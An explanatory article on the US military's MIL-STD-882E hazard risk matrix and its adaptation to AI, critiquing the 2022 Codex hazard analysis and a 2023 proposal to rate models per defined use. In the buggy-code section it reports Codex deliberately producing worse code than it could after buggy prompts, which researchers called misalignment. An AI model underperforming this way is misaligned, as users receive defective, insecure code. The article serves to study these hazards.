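# Military hazard risk matrices applied to general-purpose AI models

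## How the military hazard risk matrix works

A hazard risk matrix is a table for ranking hazards. One axis lists classes of severity (how bad the harm could be), the other lists classes of probability (how often to expect it), and each cell gives a risk level. One long-standing version is in MIL-STD-882, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard. In that standard, the risk level also determines which official must sign off before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

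In 2022, authors from OpenAI and an outside safety engineer adapted this scheme to Codex, a language model that writes code. A revised version for general multi-modal models, which handle images and other media as well as text, followed in 2023. The original scheme was developed for weapons, vehicles and other physical equipment, and it is easiest to understand when applied to them.

The military hazard risk matrix is part of the Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), also called MIL-STD-882E or 882E. The standard applies to equipment, infrastructure and software from design through disposal. A contract may require any of its 25 optional tasks. If a contract cites 882E without naming any of them, the contractor must still follow the definitions and the general requirements, which include the matrix.

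### Hazard, mishap and risk

882E defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event or series of events that results in death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or environmental damage. If fuel pools under a generator and catches fire, the pooled fuel is the hazard and the fire is the mishap. A causal factor is whatever triggers the hazard, such as a cracked fuel line.

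The harm in a mishap must be unintentional, so what a weapon does to its intended target does not count. The one exception is harm to the environment from planned events. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on the new definitions, explained that this exception lets environmental specialists use the same method as safety engineers.

Severity is the size of a mishap's potential consequences, probability is the likelihood that the mishap occurs, and risk is the combination of the two. Severity and probability ratings both describe the mishap, although people loosely speak of rating the hazard.

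### The three tables

Table I of 882E has four severity categories, with criteria for people, the environment and money side by side.

| Category | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible impact | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant, reversible impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
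| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one work day | Moderate, reversible impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness costing no work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

An outcome falls into a severity category if it meets any one of that category's criteria. A spill that permanently ruins a wetland is Category 1 even if it hurts nobody. The monetary figure includes the costs of repair or replacement, clean-up and injuries, as well as environmental liabilities and any known fines. Category 1 has no upper limit, so an accident that kills one person gets the same severity rating as one that kills a thousand.

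Table II describes each probability level twice, once for a single item, such as one truck, and once for the whole fleet or inventory.

| Level | Single item | Fleet or inventory |
|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often in the item's life | Happens continuously |
| B Probable | Will occur several times in the item's life | Will occur frequently |
| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime in the item's life | Will occur several times |
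| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible in the item's life | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it will not happen in the item's life | Unlikely, but possible |
| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur |

The two columns are easy to confuse because they use some of the same phrases for different levels. "Will occur several times" means level B for one truck and level C for the fleet. "Unlikely, but possible" means D for one truck and E for the fleet. An engineer who reads the wrong column is off by one letter, and for a Critical hazard the step from B to C changes the risk level. The time period matters as much as the number of items. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), the local safety rules of an Air Force test centre, states that hazard probability "is without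 meaning unless it is attached to a specific exposure period."

Engineers should use representative data on rates where they have them, and an appendix offers example numbers for the lettered probability levels. Without such data, they rely on the levels' written descriptions. Level F is reserved for hazards that are no longer present, and no amount of training, warning or protective equipment can move a hazard there.

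A hazard's severity category and probability level together form its risk assessment code (RAC). For example, a Catastrophic hazard at the Frequent level has the code 1A. Table III assigns each code one of four risk levels.

| Severity | A Frequent | B Probable | C Occasional | D Remote | E Improbable | F Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
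| 2 Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 3 Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 4 Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

The word Low appears only in the last row. A hazard that could kill someone never gets below Medium, however rare the mishap, unless the designers remove it altogether. (Software takes a different route through the standard, one that turns on how much control it has over hardware.)

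### One hazard from start to finish

The process around the tables has eight elements, illustrated here with an invented example. An army is buying a cargo truck with a heavy steel loading ramp that folds up on a single hydraulic cylinder. Soldiers duck under the raised ramp to reach a storage locker.

In the first element, the Program Manager (the government official responsible for the project) and the contractor document how they will handle hazards, who will accept the risks and which technical requirements apply. They also set up a hazard tracking system, a log that both can open.

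Next the team looks for hazards across the truck's whole life, including hazards from its interactions with people and other equipment. The team finds worn cylinder seals in records from older vehicles and logs the hazard (a heavy ramp that one cylinder holds above a walkway), the causal factor (a leaking seal) and the mishap (the ramp falls on a soldier).

The third element is the rating. The mishap could kill someone, so the severity is 1. The old records suggest that a ramp will come down on someone several times across the fleet. That is level C in the fleet column, so the code is 1C and the risk is High. This first rating is the initial risk, and it stays in the log as a fixed baseline.

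The fourth element is the search for mitigation measures. The Department of Defense ranks them in what it calls the system safety design order of precedence, from most to least effective:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design or material. The truck could have a ramp that slides out from under the bed, with nothing overhead.
2. Alter the design to cut severity or probability. A lighter ramp might break an arm where the steel one kills, and a second cylinder would make a fall rarer.
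3. Add an engineered feature or device. A mechanical latch could catch the ramp whenever it is up, whatever the hydraulics do.
4. Add a warning device, such as a horn that sounds when the pressure drops.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment: a placard, a rule against walking under the ramp, a helmet.

The team moves down the list only when the better options are not feasible or do not do enough. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, it should avoid depending on the fifth step alone. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex puts the chance of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1 in its rules, so its analysts may claim no better than level C when a major mitigation depends on human action.

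Suppose the sliding ramp does not fit the chassis and a lighter ramp cannot bear the cargo. The team chooses the latch, keeps the placard as a supplement, and logs a target risk of 1E, which is Medium. The target is the risk level the Program Manager plans to reach, and nobody has yet shown that the latch will reduce the risk to that level.

The fifth element is reducing the risk. The team weighs cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and builds the latch. The sixth is verifying that the latch works. Engineers drain the cylinder with the ramp raised to see whether the latch holds, then repeat the trial in cold and mud. If the latch sometimes fails to engage when caked with dirt, the evidence supports level D but not level E, so the code is 1D and the risk is Serious.

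Acceptance is the seventh element. The right authority must accept the risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to the hazard. One system may need several acceptances, because under 882E each applies to an "event", such as a field test or the first delivery to units, and to the system's exact configuration at that time. If soldiers tested an early truck that still lacked its latch, someone would have to accept a High risk for that test.

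The eighth element continues for the life of the truck. The programme office updates the log as parts, users and missions change. If field reports show ramps falling more often than the tests suggested, the team raises the rating and resubmits the risk for acceptance.

### Who signs

In practice, a rating determines which official signs off on the risk. Pentagon acquisition policy, rather than 882E itself, assigns this authority. The table lists the authorities as they stood in 2012, according to Rodriguez, and the codes that lead to each.

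| Risk level | Codes | Who accepts the risk | Must the users agree first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B | Component Acquisition Executive | Yes |
| Serious | 1D, 2C, 3A, 3B | Program Executive Office | Yes |
| Medium | 1E, 2D, 2E, 3C, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Program Manager | No formal agreement |
| Low | 4C, 4D, 4E | Program Manager | No formal agreement |

The Component Acquisition Executive is the top buying official of a military department or agency, and a Program Executive Office oversees a group of related programmes. The users' agreement comes from a representative equal in rank to the person signing, so a senior official cannot pressure a junior officer into agreeing.

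The code determines who signs for a risk, and so whose name is on the document if a ramp kills somebody. A Program Manager who wants to field the truck can sign for the ramp at 1E. At 1D, someone more senior, with less at stake in this one truck's schedule, must decide, and the soldiers' own command must concur. The manager therefore has a reason to hope for 1E, which is presumably part of why the log must show the basis for each rating and why both parties can read it.

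The matrix does not rule out any level of risk. Acceptable risk is defined as risk that the proper authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, and a Component Acquisition Executive may accept even a 1A risk. A named person is responsible for the decision and judges how much risk is too much. Local rules can be stricter. At the Arnold complex, for example, analysts may not even submit an analysis for review if people would still face a High risk after mitigation.

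The requirement for a signature before exposure was added after the matrix was created. The previous edition, 882D, used the concept of residual mishap risk, the risk that remained after all mitigation, which an official accepted once. According to Rodriguez, the Pentagon changed its policy on 7 March 2007 to require acceptance before any exposure to a known hazard. 882E then dropped the older concept, partly because it had encouraged programmes to "close" a hazard and stop looking for further reductions.

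### Changing the tables

A $10 million loss is more serious for a radio programme than for an aircraft carrier programme, so 882E allows some tailoring. Every programme must use the definitions in Tables I and II and the codes in Table III unless the relevant part of the Department has formally approved a tailored version under its own policy. Any alternative must derive from those three tables, and neither contractors nor Program Managers can substitute a matrix or change a threshold without that approval.

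Earlier editions left users more room to adapt the definitions. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), known as 882D, offered "suggested" tables in an appendix for use unless otherwise specified, and Program Managers could develop definitions to suit their own programmes. The Department's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), the previous edition, known as 882C, noted that some adaptation was generally necessary because terms such as "system loss" and "severe injury" had no meaning until the parties agreed on one.

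Formal tailoring does happen. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019) is a 20-page document that revises a version from November 2012. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex has gone further and merged the four risk levels into three:

- High stays High, and the commander of the complex approves it.
- Serious becomes Medium, for a group or division chief to approve.
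- Medium and Low together become Low, for a squadron chief.

Approvals there also expire after one year for High risks, two for Medium and three for Low.

Because of the merger, a catastrophic but improbable hazard is rated Medium under 882E but Low at the Arnold complex. An outsider therefore learns little from the label "Low" alone. The code 1E is more informative, provided both sides define 1 and E the same way.

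### Editions and names

Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › Historical Revision Information* dates the first edition to 15 July 1969 and lists it as 22 pages long. The most relevant later change is a change of names, because writers outside the military still use the old ones.

In 882C, the combination of severity and probability was called the hazard risk index, or HRI. In 882D it became the mishap risk assessment value, a number from 1 to 20. A Catastrophic and Frequent hazard scored 1, a Critical and Frequent one scored 3, and a Negligible and Improbable one scored 20. Values 1 to 5 were High, 6 to 9 Serious, 10 to 17 Medium and 18 to 20 Low. 882E replaced both terms with a single one, the risk assessment code.

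882E replaced the numerical values in 882D's example matrix with codes, but its Table III assigns all twenty cells the same risk levels. It no longer ranks cells within a level. For example, 882D ranked 1A, with a value of 1, ahead of 2B, with a value of 5, while 882E classifies both as High.

More fundamental changes affected what probability and severity mean. In 882C, hazard probability was the chance that the events creating the hazard would occur, while in 882E it is the chance of the mishap. For the truck, this means rating how often a ramp lands on someone instead of how often a seal fails, which is much more frequent. Severity was based on "the worst credible mishap" in 882C and "the most reasonable credible mishap" in 882D, while the criteria in 882E list what a hazard "could result in". Staff at the Arnold complex have instructions to rate the worst credible outcome.

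The money thresholds rose too. In 882D, published in 2000, a loss above $1 million was Catastrophic (category 1). Under 882E, a $5 million accident is category 2. The 882D edition also tied the more serious environmental damage to breaches of law or regulation, and 882E dropped that test.

In 1993, the Department of Defense had assessors separate hazards with the same index by "risk impact", which included social, economic and political effects. The department's example was a small release of radioactive material that causes no physical damage but does a programme extreme social and political harm. The 2000 edition kept this step as an option, but the general requirements of 882E have no counterpart to it.

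The edition in force is 882E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, described the change a month later. The change was made to incorporate the Pentagon's policy on reducing harm to civilians in war. It added a definition of civilian harm and included civilian-harm requirements among the examples of requirements that a programme should identify and document. It also tightened the contractual language and updated references. Hales lists no changes to Tables I to III, and the Arnold rules of May 2026 cite Table III of the changed edition with the same four risk levels.

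There is no sign yet of an 882F. A joint working group, chartered in September 2021, has been deciding whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government, as federal law requires agencies to do where practical. The group considered 31 outside standards and found only one worth a full evaluation, GEIA-STD-0010 Rev A from the engineering society SAE International, which it rejected in December 2022. Hales reported that its faults included having no mandatory matrix and no requirement to get approval before exposing people to a hazard.

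By October 2024 the group's technical team had found 62 gaps in 882E. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing from the Pentagon's engineering office, DeLuca and Vega (2024) said the Air Force would prepare an 882F, in stages, only if the working group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety*, a commercial catalogue page, lists Change 1 as the current edition. The document history on GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice for System Safety* still had no later entry in September 2026.

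## The 2022 hazard analysis of OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI made Codex by further training one of its GPT language models on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Given a comment or an unfinished function, Codex generated the lines likely to come next. Programmers used it through Copilot, GitHub's tool for suggesting code in the editor. On 10 August 2021, OpenAI also began offering it in a private beta through an API, which let other software send requests to the model (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI deprecated the original models in March 2023 and reused the name in 2025 for a coding agent, so the ratings below do not apply to the current product.

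Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) adapted the military matrix to Codex in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. Khlaaf did the work while at OpenAI, and the other four authors list OpenAI as their employer. All five also helped write *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex and contains much of the experimental evidence for the ratings.

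### Testing the model first

The engineers in the truck example could look up how hydraulic ramps fail. Analysts usually have such knowledge and rely on it without stating it, but little of it existed for large language models. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore tested what Codex could do before rating what might go wrong, an order they admit may seem counter-intuitive.

They also wanted a different kind of test. Existing measures, such as a count of the independent paths through a program, describe the finished code and reveal little about how hard the request was. So the authors graded the requests, by how abstract the description was and how much the program had to keep track of. Codex's results were uneven:

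- It did fairly well at relating two or three variables and struggled with four or more.
- It could follow a rule such as "never divide by zero" in a short task, but failed on more complex and unusual ones.
- It solved none of the tasks in which several processes run at once and have to coordinate.
- It worked best within a single function or module. A specification for a whole system, such as an aircraft, was beyond it.

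The authors report these results qualitatively and note that a human expert has to interpret and classify the model's outputs. Chen and colleagues had measured one of the weaknesses using artificial tasks that chained simple text operations, such as converting to lower case or removing every third character. Each extra operation cut the 12-billion-parameter model's success rate by a factor of roughly two to three, whereas a human programmer who can chain two such operations can chain any number.

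The test results informed the probability ratings. If a model cannot write aircraft software, it is unlikely to help anyone build a missile. But the tests measured programming skill, and only one of the three hazards with published ratings depends mainly on Codex's skill. The other two concern stereotypes in the code it suggests and its tendency to copy users' mistakes, and the evidence on those comes from the 2021 paper.

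### Six sources of hazards

The analysts looked for hazards from six sources:

- Applications, meaning what people build with the model. These range from health services and political microtargeting to safety-critical systems.
- Alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour accords with the user's intentions. One hazard here is code that looks correct but does something other than what the user wanted, which can mislead novices in particular.
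- System design and implementation. Developers may trust the model so much that they miss safety problems they would have caught by hand, which the authors call "falling asleep at the wheel".
- Regulatory and legal oversight, including copyright, privacy and export control.
- Defence and security.
- Economic and environmental impacts, such as lost programming jobs and the energy that the model consumes.

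The authors compare this search to a system hazard analysis, the military task that examines a whole system, including its subsystems. Their published findings have no separate heading for defence and security. Vulnerable code and help for weapons builders both appear under applications.

Much of this list falls outside 882E. The standard covers unintentional harm, but a hostile group that builds a weapon with Codex intends the harm. Job losses don't fit the military definitions either, because they are neither an injury nor damage to property. The analysis kept the rating method but applied it to misuse and social change as well as accidents, so it needed new definitions of severity.

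### Four severity categories, four kinds of loss

Khlaaf and colleagues considered the standard severity definitions insufficient for the safety issues that language models raise. They kept four categories, renamed the lower two, and added harms that a model's output could cause.

| Category | Harms similar to those in the military scale | Harms added for language models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death; permanent total disability; system loss; significant, irreversible environmental impact | Direct harm |
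| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability; injuries that may put several people in hospital; significant, reversible environmental impact | Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation; discriminatory harm; consequential error affecting many people |
| 3 Major | Injury to a few people; moderate, reversible environmental impact | Consequential error affecting a few people |
| 4 Minor | Injury with no long-term harm; minimal environmental impact | Consequential error with no long-term harm |

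The Codex analysis drops the dollar thresholds. It includes "system loss" in the top category, as the 1993 edition, 882C, did but 882E does not. The analysis does not define the term, and it is not obvious what losing the system would mean for an API.

The added harms have definitions of their own. All of them concern information that the API creates or provides.

| Loss | What it covers | One of the authors' examples |
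|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Causing, or adding to the risk of, physical, emotional or psychological injury, or damage to property or the environment; also denying people important services, infringing human rights, or eroding social and democratic structures | Abusive content that makes someone suffer |
| Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation | Being a significant cause of someone's harming themselves, other people, property or the environment, or of their turning to extremism | Recommendations that steer users towards hateful content |
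| Discriminatory harm | Contributing to systemic harm against a group | Hidden discrimination between applicants for loans or jobs |
| Consequential error | Leading people or institutions into misjudgements that make someone's life worse | A tool that claims to detect criminality from a person's appearance |

Consequential error excludes harmless mistakes. A wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating does not count.

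Direct harm has no such lower limit, and it appears only in Category 1. Taken literally, this puts abusive text that upsets one user, or property damage as minor as a scratched car, in the same Catastrophic category as a death. The scale also contradicts itself, because injury appears in Categories 2, 3 and 4 as well. A sprained wrist resulting from Codex's output is Category 1 under the definition of direct harm but Category 4 under the severity table. Oddly, persuading a user to commit a direct harm is in Category 2, one step below the harm itself.

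The Catastrophic category was presumably meant only for grave direct harms, since otherwise the lower categories would rarely apply. But the paper gives no threshold, so a second team using the same tables could reasonably reach different ratings.

The definition of Category 2 (Critical) is ambiguous about discriminatory harm. It covers a list of harms, ending with discriminatory harm, "that may result in hospitalization of multiple people". If the condition applies to the whole list, then discrimination that puts nobody in hospital is not Critical. If it applies only to injuries, as a similar condition does in 882E, then every instance of discriminatory harm is Critical, however slight, because Categories 3 and 4 do not mention discrimination. The second reading fits the paper's ratings better.

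### From a code to a decision

The authors used 882E's probability levels A to E and left out F. They say numerical data were not always obtainable for such a new model, so they judged the levels qualitatively, with the capability tests as a guide. They do not say whether they used the military descriptions for a single item or for a whole fleet, or what would count as one item when the product is an online service.

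Each code in the resulting hazard risk index (HRI) leads to one of four decisions. The table pairs these decisions, in order, with the four risk levels of 882E.

| Decision for Codex | Codes | 882E risk level | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable: stop operations and fix at once | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, **3A** | High | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B |
| Undesirable: upper management accepts or rejects the risk | 1D, 2C, **2D**, 3B, **3C** | Serious | 1D, 2C, 3A, 3B |
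| Acceptable with management review | 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Medium | 1E, 2D, 2E, 3C, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
| Acceptable without review | 4C, 4D, 4E | Low | 4C, 4D, 4E |

Seventeen of the twenty codes fall in the same position. The other three, in bold, are one step stricter for Codex.

The three stricter cells reflect a difference between two example matrices in the 1993 appendix to 882C, not a change made for AI. In the first, the Department of Defense sorted the twenty codes into exactly the groups that the Codex paper uses, labelled "Unacceptable", "Undesirable", "Acceptable with review" and "Acceptable without review". The second numbers the cells from 1 to 20, and its groups match the four risk levels in today's 882E.

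*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* cites only 882E and calls its index standard, without giving a source for the groups. They may come from 882C directly or from a later document that copied it. The term "hazard risk index" also suggests an origin in 882C, since 882E no longer uses it. This doesn't make the groups wrong, but it does mean that nobody should read the strictness of 3A, 2D or 3C as a finding about language models.

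The Department of Defense also made only limited claims for the original. It described both matrices as examples that "do not fit all programs", although the first became the default for any contract that cited 882C without choosing specific tasks.

The changes in wording matter more than the three cells. Under 882C, a hazard in the worst group "might require immediate corrective action", whereas the Codex analysis requires operations to stop. This is also stricter than 882E, which lets a senior official accept a High risk.

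The Codex version also changes who decides whether to accept an undesirable risk. In the 1993 example, the decision belongs to the "managing activity", which usually means the government body buying the system. In the Codex version, it belongs to "upper-management". A weapons contractor had to persuade its customer that a risk was worth taking, whereas a company using the Codex rule has to persuade only its own executives. The rule doesn't name a specific official or require users to agree.

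### The three published ratings

Khlaaf and colleagues published three entries from their hazard log as a simplified sample. Two come from applications and one from alignment.

| | Help with safety-critical systems | Biased code | Buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone enters a high-level description of an aerospace or weapons system, and Codex writes part of it | Someone uses Codex to write code that classifies people by gender, race or another sensitive trait | A programmer's prompt contains a bug, and Copilot continues it with more defects |
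| Feared effect | Hostile states or groups build such systems more easily, and people die | An application misgenders people or reinforces stereotypes | Vulnerable code compromises the security and privacy of the people who use the software |
| First rating | 1E | 2B | 2B |
| Controls | Rate limiting; limits on generating nested or helper functions | Usage and access policies; blocked completions; documentation; curated training data | Static analysis and security tools; targeted training; documentation |
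| Rating after controls | 3E | 2C | 2C |
| Planned checks | Continuous evaluation of capabilities | Red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output); continuous evaluation | Red teaming; human evaluation |
| Decision before controls | Acceptable with management review | Stop operations | Stop operations |
| Decision after controls | Acceptable with management review | Upper management decides | Upper management decides |

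#### Help with safety-critical systems

The severity is 1 because people could die. The probability is E because Codex could handle only small, tightly specified tasks. The rating therefore has to be redone for each more capable model.

After controls the rating falls to 3E, which leads to the same decision as 1E. It is unclear how the controls could reduce severity. Rate limiting, which caps the number of requests a customer can send in a given time, might slow a group using Codex to write missile software, but it would not make the finished missile less deadly. A Category 3 hazard is one whose worst outcome is an injury or a consequential error affecting a few people.

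The authors describe rate limits as a main way to reduce the risk from applications and users until there is confidence in other controls, and they suggest watching for unusual volumes of requests as a possible sign of malicious use. Chen and colleagues also list rate limiting among the ways to curb misuse, along with monitoring and user review. These are reasons to expect fewer incidents, but not less severe ones. Rate limits could arguably reduce severity by leaving the group with only fragments of code, and so with a cruder and less dangerous weapon. The authors do not make this argument, and it would better support restricting helper functions than capping requests.

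But the probability was already at E, the lowest level on the scale, so only severity could still change if the analysts wanted the rating to show some benefit from the controls. That may be why 1E became 3E, though the paper doesn't explain the change. The analysts could have left the code at 1E and recorded the controls beside it.

#### Biased code

The evidence comes from probes Chen and colleagues ran in 2021. Codex often completed a function named "gender" as if there were only two genders. For a function named "race", many of the most common completions used a few mutually exclusive categories, and several used only "white", "black" or "none". In a few cases, the researchers started with code to classify people by age, and Codex went on to suggest classifying them by emotion.

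In these probes, Codex readily produced such code when the prompt invited it. The probes are much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary programmer would encounter it, and Chen and colleagues caution that some prompts were leading and that they tested the model without output filters. Level B (Probable) is a judgement that goes beyond this evidence.

In the same entry, Khlaaf and colleagues call the distribution of harm a critical consideration along with severity, probability and frequency. They considered distribution wherever harm might fall mainly on one group, but they give no rule for how it should change a code. A reader therefore cannot tell whether this hazard would have scored lower if the same harm had been spread evenly across the population.

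#### Buggy code

This hazard has the best experimental support of the three. Chen and colleagues wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 programming problems, with errors such as a count that is off by one. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three solved examples, which were correct in one condition and contained the bugs in another. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, even though its results after correct ones showed that it could do better. An instruction to write correct code regardless of earlier bugs helped only a little. The gap between the two conditions was wider for larger models.

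The researchers took this as evidence of misalignment, because the model could write better code but did not. They considered the simpler explanation that buggy prompts confused the model because they were so unlike its training data, but thought this unlikely to matter much, since code on GitHub is full of such bugs.

The 2021 Codex paper described behaviour like this as "unlikely to cause significant harm in current models", but expected it to become more dangerous as models improved. The 2022 analysis rated the hazard 2B, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement, especially since all five of its authors had also co-written the 2021 paper. The difference may be partly because the 2021 statement is about research models, while the 2B rating is for a widely used product before any controls are applied. The 2022 analysis does not discuss the change.

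The proposed controls would not catch all of these bugs. Tools that check a program's syntax miss an off-by-one error because the code is valid and often runs without an error message. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what it should, could catch more, but Khlaaf and colleagues say the languages Codex mainly writes are not suited to it.

### One letter between stopping and continuing

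For both 2B hazards, the rule is to stop operations, but if their probability fell to level C, executives could decide to continue. In 882C's example numbers, level B covers probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and level C covers those between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The Codex entries give no numbers for the levels, so a reader cannot tell how much rarer biased or buggy code would have to become to reach level C.

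The vague definition of direct harm matters most here. Biased code that misgenders people could cause emotional injury, and vulnerable code could lead to property damage. Both fit the definition, which would put these hazards in Category 1. This would make no difference before controls, because 1B and 2B both mean stop. After controls, however, 1C still means stop while 2C does not, so a team that applied the published definition literally would have had to halt the service for either hazard, even if every control worked as planned.

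Deployment of Codex continued through Copilot, which GitHub (2022) released to all developers on 21 June 2022, for $10 a month, about a month before the hazard analysis appeared. Silicon Republic's *GitHub's code-writing AI is now available for all developers* (2022) reported that more than 1.2 million developers had used Copilot during its preview. The release does not prove that anyone broke the decision rule, because the 2B ratings describe the risk before controls, and executives may have accepted a 2C rating once some controls were in place. But the paper does not say which controls were running, who accepted the remaining risk, or whether anyone used the rule for a real release.

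The paper also gives no evidence that the controls brought either hazard down to 2C. The authors concede that it is "still an open question" how far each control lowers the index, which would take evaluation over time to answer. Their log lists checks to carry out but no results. In 882E's terms, 2C is a target risk, like the truck's 1E before anyone had tested the latch. The current rating remains 2B until someone verifies the reduction.

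### Choosing the controls

The paper proposes many controls beyond those in the three entries. Some are small changes to the product. For example, Copilot could suggest "female" only after the user types "fem", when the intention is clearer than after "f". It could also highlight generated code, or pause between suggestions to give users time to read them. Other controls are research projects, such as redesigning the model so that its output follows the grammar of a programming language.

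The authors do not rank these controls, arguing that the right priorities depend on the particular system, its costs and its model's capabilities. They recommend keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle they trace to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Under ALARP, a developer weighs the safety benefit of each control against its cost.

ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) is looser than the Department of Defense's order of precedence for mitigation measures. Half of the controls for biased code are documentation and usage policies, which would rank near the bottom of that order. The other half, blocking completions and curating the training data, would rank higher. A developer following ALARP could choose the documentation first because it is cheap.

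### Hazards without published ratings

Khlaaf and colleagues say they left out many hazards and their analyses for lack of space. Their findings describe hazards beyond the three in the sample, including unclear legal liability, barriers for marginalised users and the concentration of economic power, but give no codes for them. Readers therefore cannot tell how many hazards the team rated unacceptable, whether the three published entries are typical, or how the severity scale would apply to a hazard such as job displacement, which does not closely resemble any of the scale's examples.

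The authors recommend that a team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law carry out the assessment. This mix of backgrounds should help the team find a wider range of hazards. It helps less with agreeing on the codes, since a lawyer and an engineer could read "direct harm" differently and the text would support both readings.

The entry for biased code is also unusually broad. Its source is listed as "Application - All usages", so a single risk code has to cover every program that anyone might write with Codex. The same assumption about gender could mislabel a character in a hobbyist's game or deny a patient the right medical screening, and these harms differ in severity and probability. The authors acknowledge that evaluation should also cover specific contexts of use, and the 2023 revision of the scheme starts from that problem.

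## Limiting the rating to a defined use

A hazard rating depends on the setting. The truck's ramp scored 1C because soldiers duck under it to reach a locker, and the same ramp would hurt fewer people on a truck without that locker. Engineers can say where a cargo truck will go and who will stand near it. But people can use a general-purpose AI model for many different tasks, so its maker usually cannot say where it will be used or who will be exposed to its hazards.

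*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed rating a model separately for each use. Khlaaf, one of the Codex analysis's two primary authors, was by then working at the security company Trail of Bits. She criticised the 2022 method for leaving it unclear how to apply the scheme "across a multitude of applications", especially for general multi-modal models, and found its six hazard sources too general to support a systematic search.

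Khlaaf draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She considers it unproductive to assume that someone must first work out how to evaluate a general model on every conceivable task.

### The operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. The term comes from automated driving. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper 2* gives the examples of a slow shuttle that follows predefined urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system for four-lane divided roads in dry weather. Good results for the motorway system are little evidence of how it would perform on a city street in snow.

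*A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018) described such domains for the US road safety agency. Khlaaf kept its structure of categories and subcategories but had to devise categories that suit AI. She also had to work out how to use a domain in a risk assessment, because the report gave no guidance on this.

A domain can also be unlimited, as it is for a level 5 automated vehicle, which could operate anywhere. *Road Vehicles*, an international standard for describing these domains, applies mainly to vehicles at levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves only in certain conditions. A general-purpose model with no stated use is much like a level 5 vehicle, and a description that excludes no uses gives an assessor little basis for a rating.

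### Five lists

Khlaaf's domain has five categories. The counts below are of the most specific entries in each of her lists.

| Category | What the assessor specifies | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | 17 | Human health; law; journalism and media |
| Users and agents | The people involved, including those whose data the system uses | 16 | End user; data subject; data labeller |
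| Vector | The part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads | 17 | Training data; source code; API |
| Protected characteristics | The groups that might bear the harm | 19 | Race; disability; language |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose or have compromised | 7 | Data; computing power; staff |

Nine of the sixteen user roles are for a "human in the loop", a person designers place inside an automated process. Khlaaf separates these roles because developers sometimes cite such a person as proof of safety without saying what the person is supposed to do.

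The assessor picks an application and a level of detail, such as the overall design or the source code, then looks for hazards that arise when entries from the other lists interact. Suppose a hospital wants a general-purpose language model to rewrite discharge notes in plain words for patients, which makes the application human health. Combining "end user", "input data" and "language" suggests that a patient who reads little English could get a mistranslated dose. Combining "data subject", "API" and "health status" suggests that confidential diagnoses could leak to the company that runs the model. If the assessor chooses a human in the loop who corrects drafts, a busy nurse might approve a wrong one.

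This is more systematic than starting from a heading such as "Applications", but the lists work mainly as prompts for finding hazards. Unlike the motorway system's domain, which excludes rain, a choice such as "race" or "data" does not exclude any conditions of use. The hospital would still have to write down its limits, such as which languages and kinds of note the model may handle.

### The skin-cancer classifier

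Khlaaf's template contains one rated entry, for an image classifier that looks for skin cancer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design: model training |
| Hazard | The training data do not properly represent some groups |
| Trigger | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin |
| Application | Human health |
| User | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
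| Asset | Data |
| Potential effect | The classifier misses a cancer or calls it benign |
| Hazard risk index | 2B |
| Recommended mitigations | Blank |
| Index after mitigation | Blank |

Unlike the broad Codex entry for biased code, this entry traces a plausible route from a flaw in the data to a harmed patient. Its risk code is less convincing, because a missed skin cancer can kill and death belongs in Category 1. Category 2 fits the discrimination, but the entry does not explain why that should outweigh the possible death.

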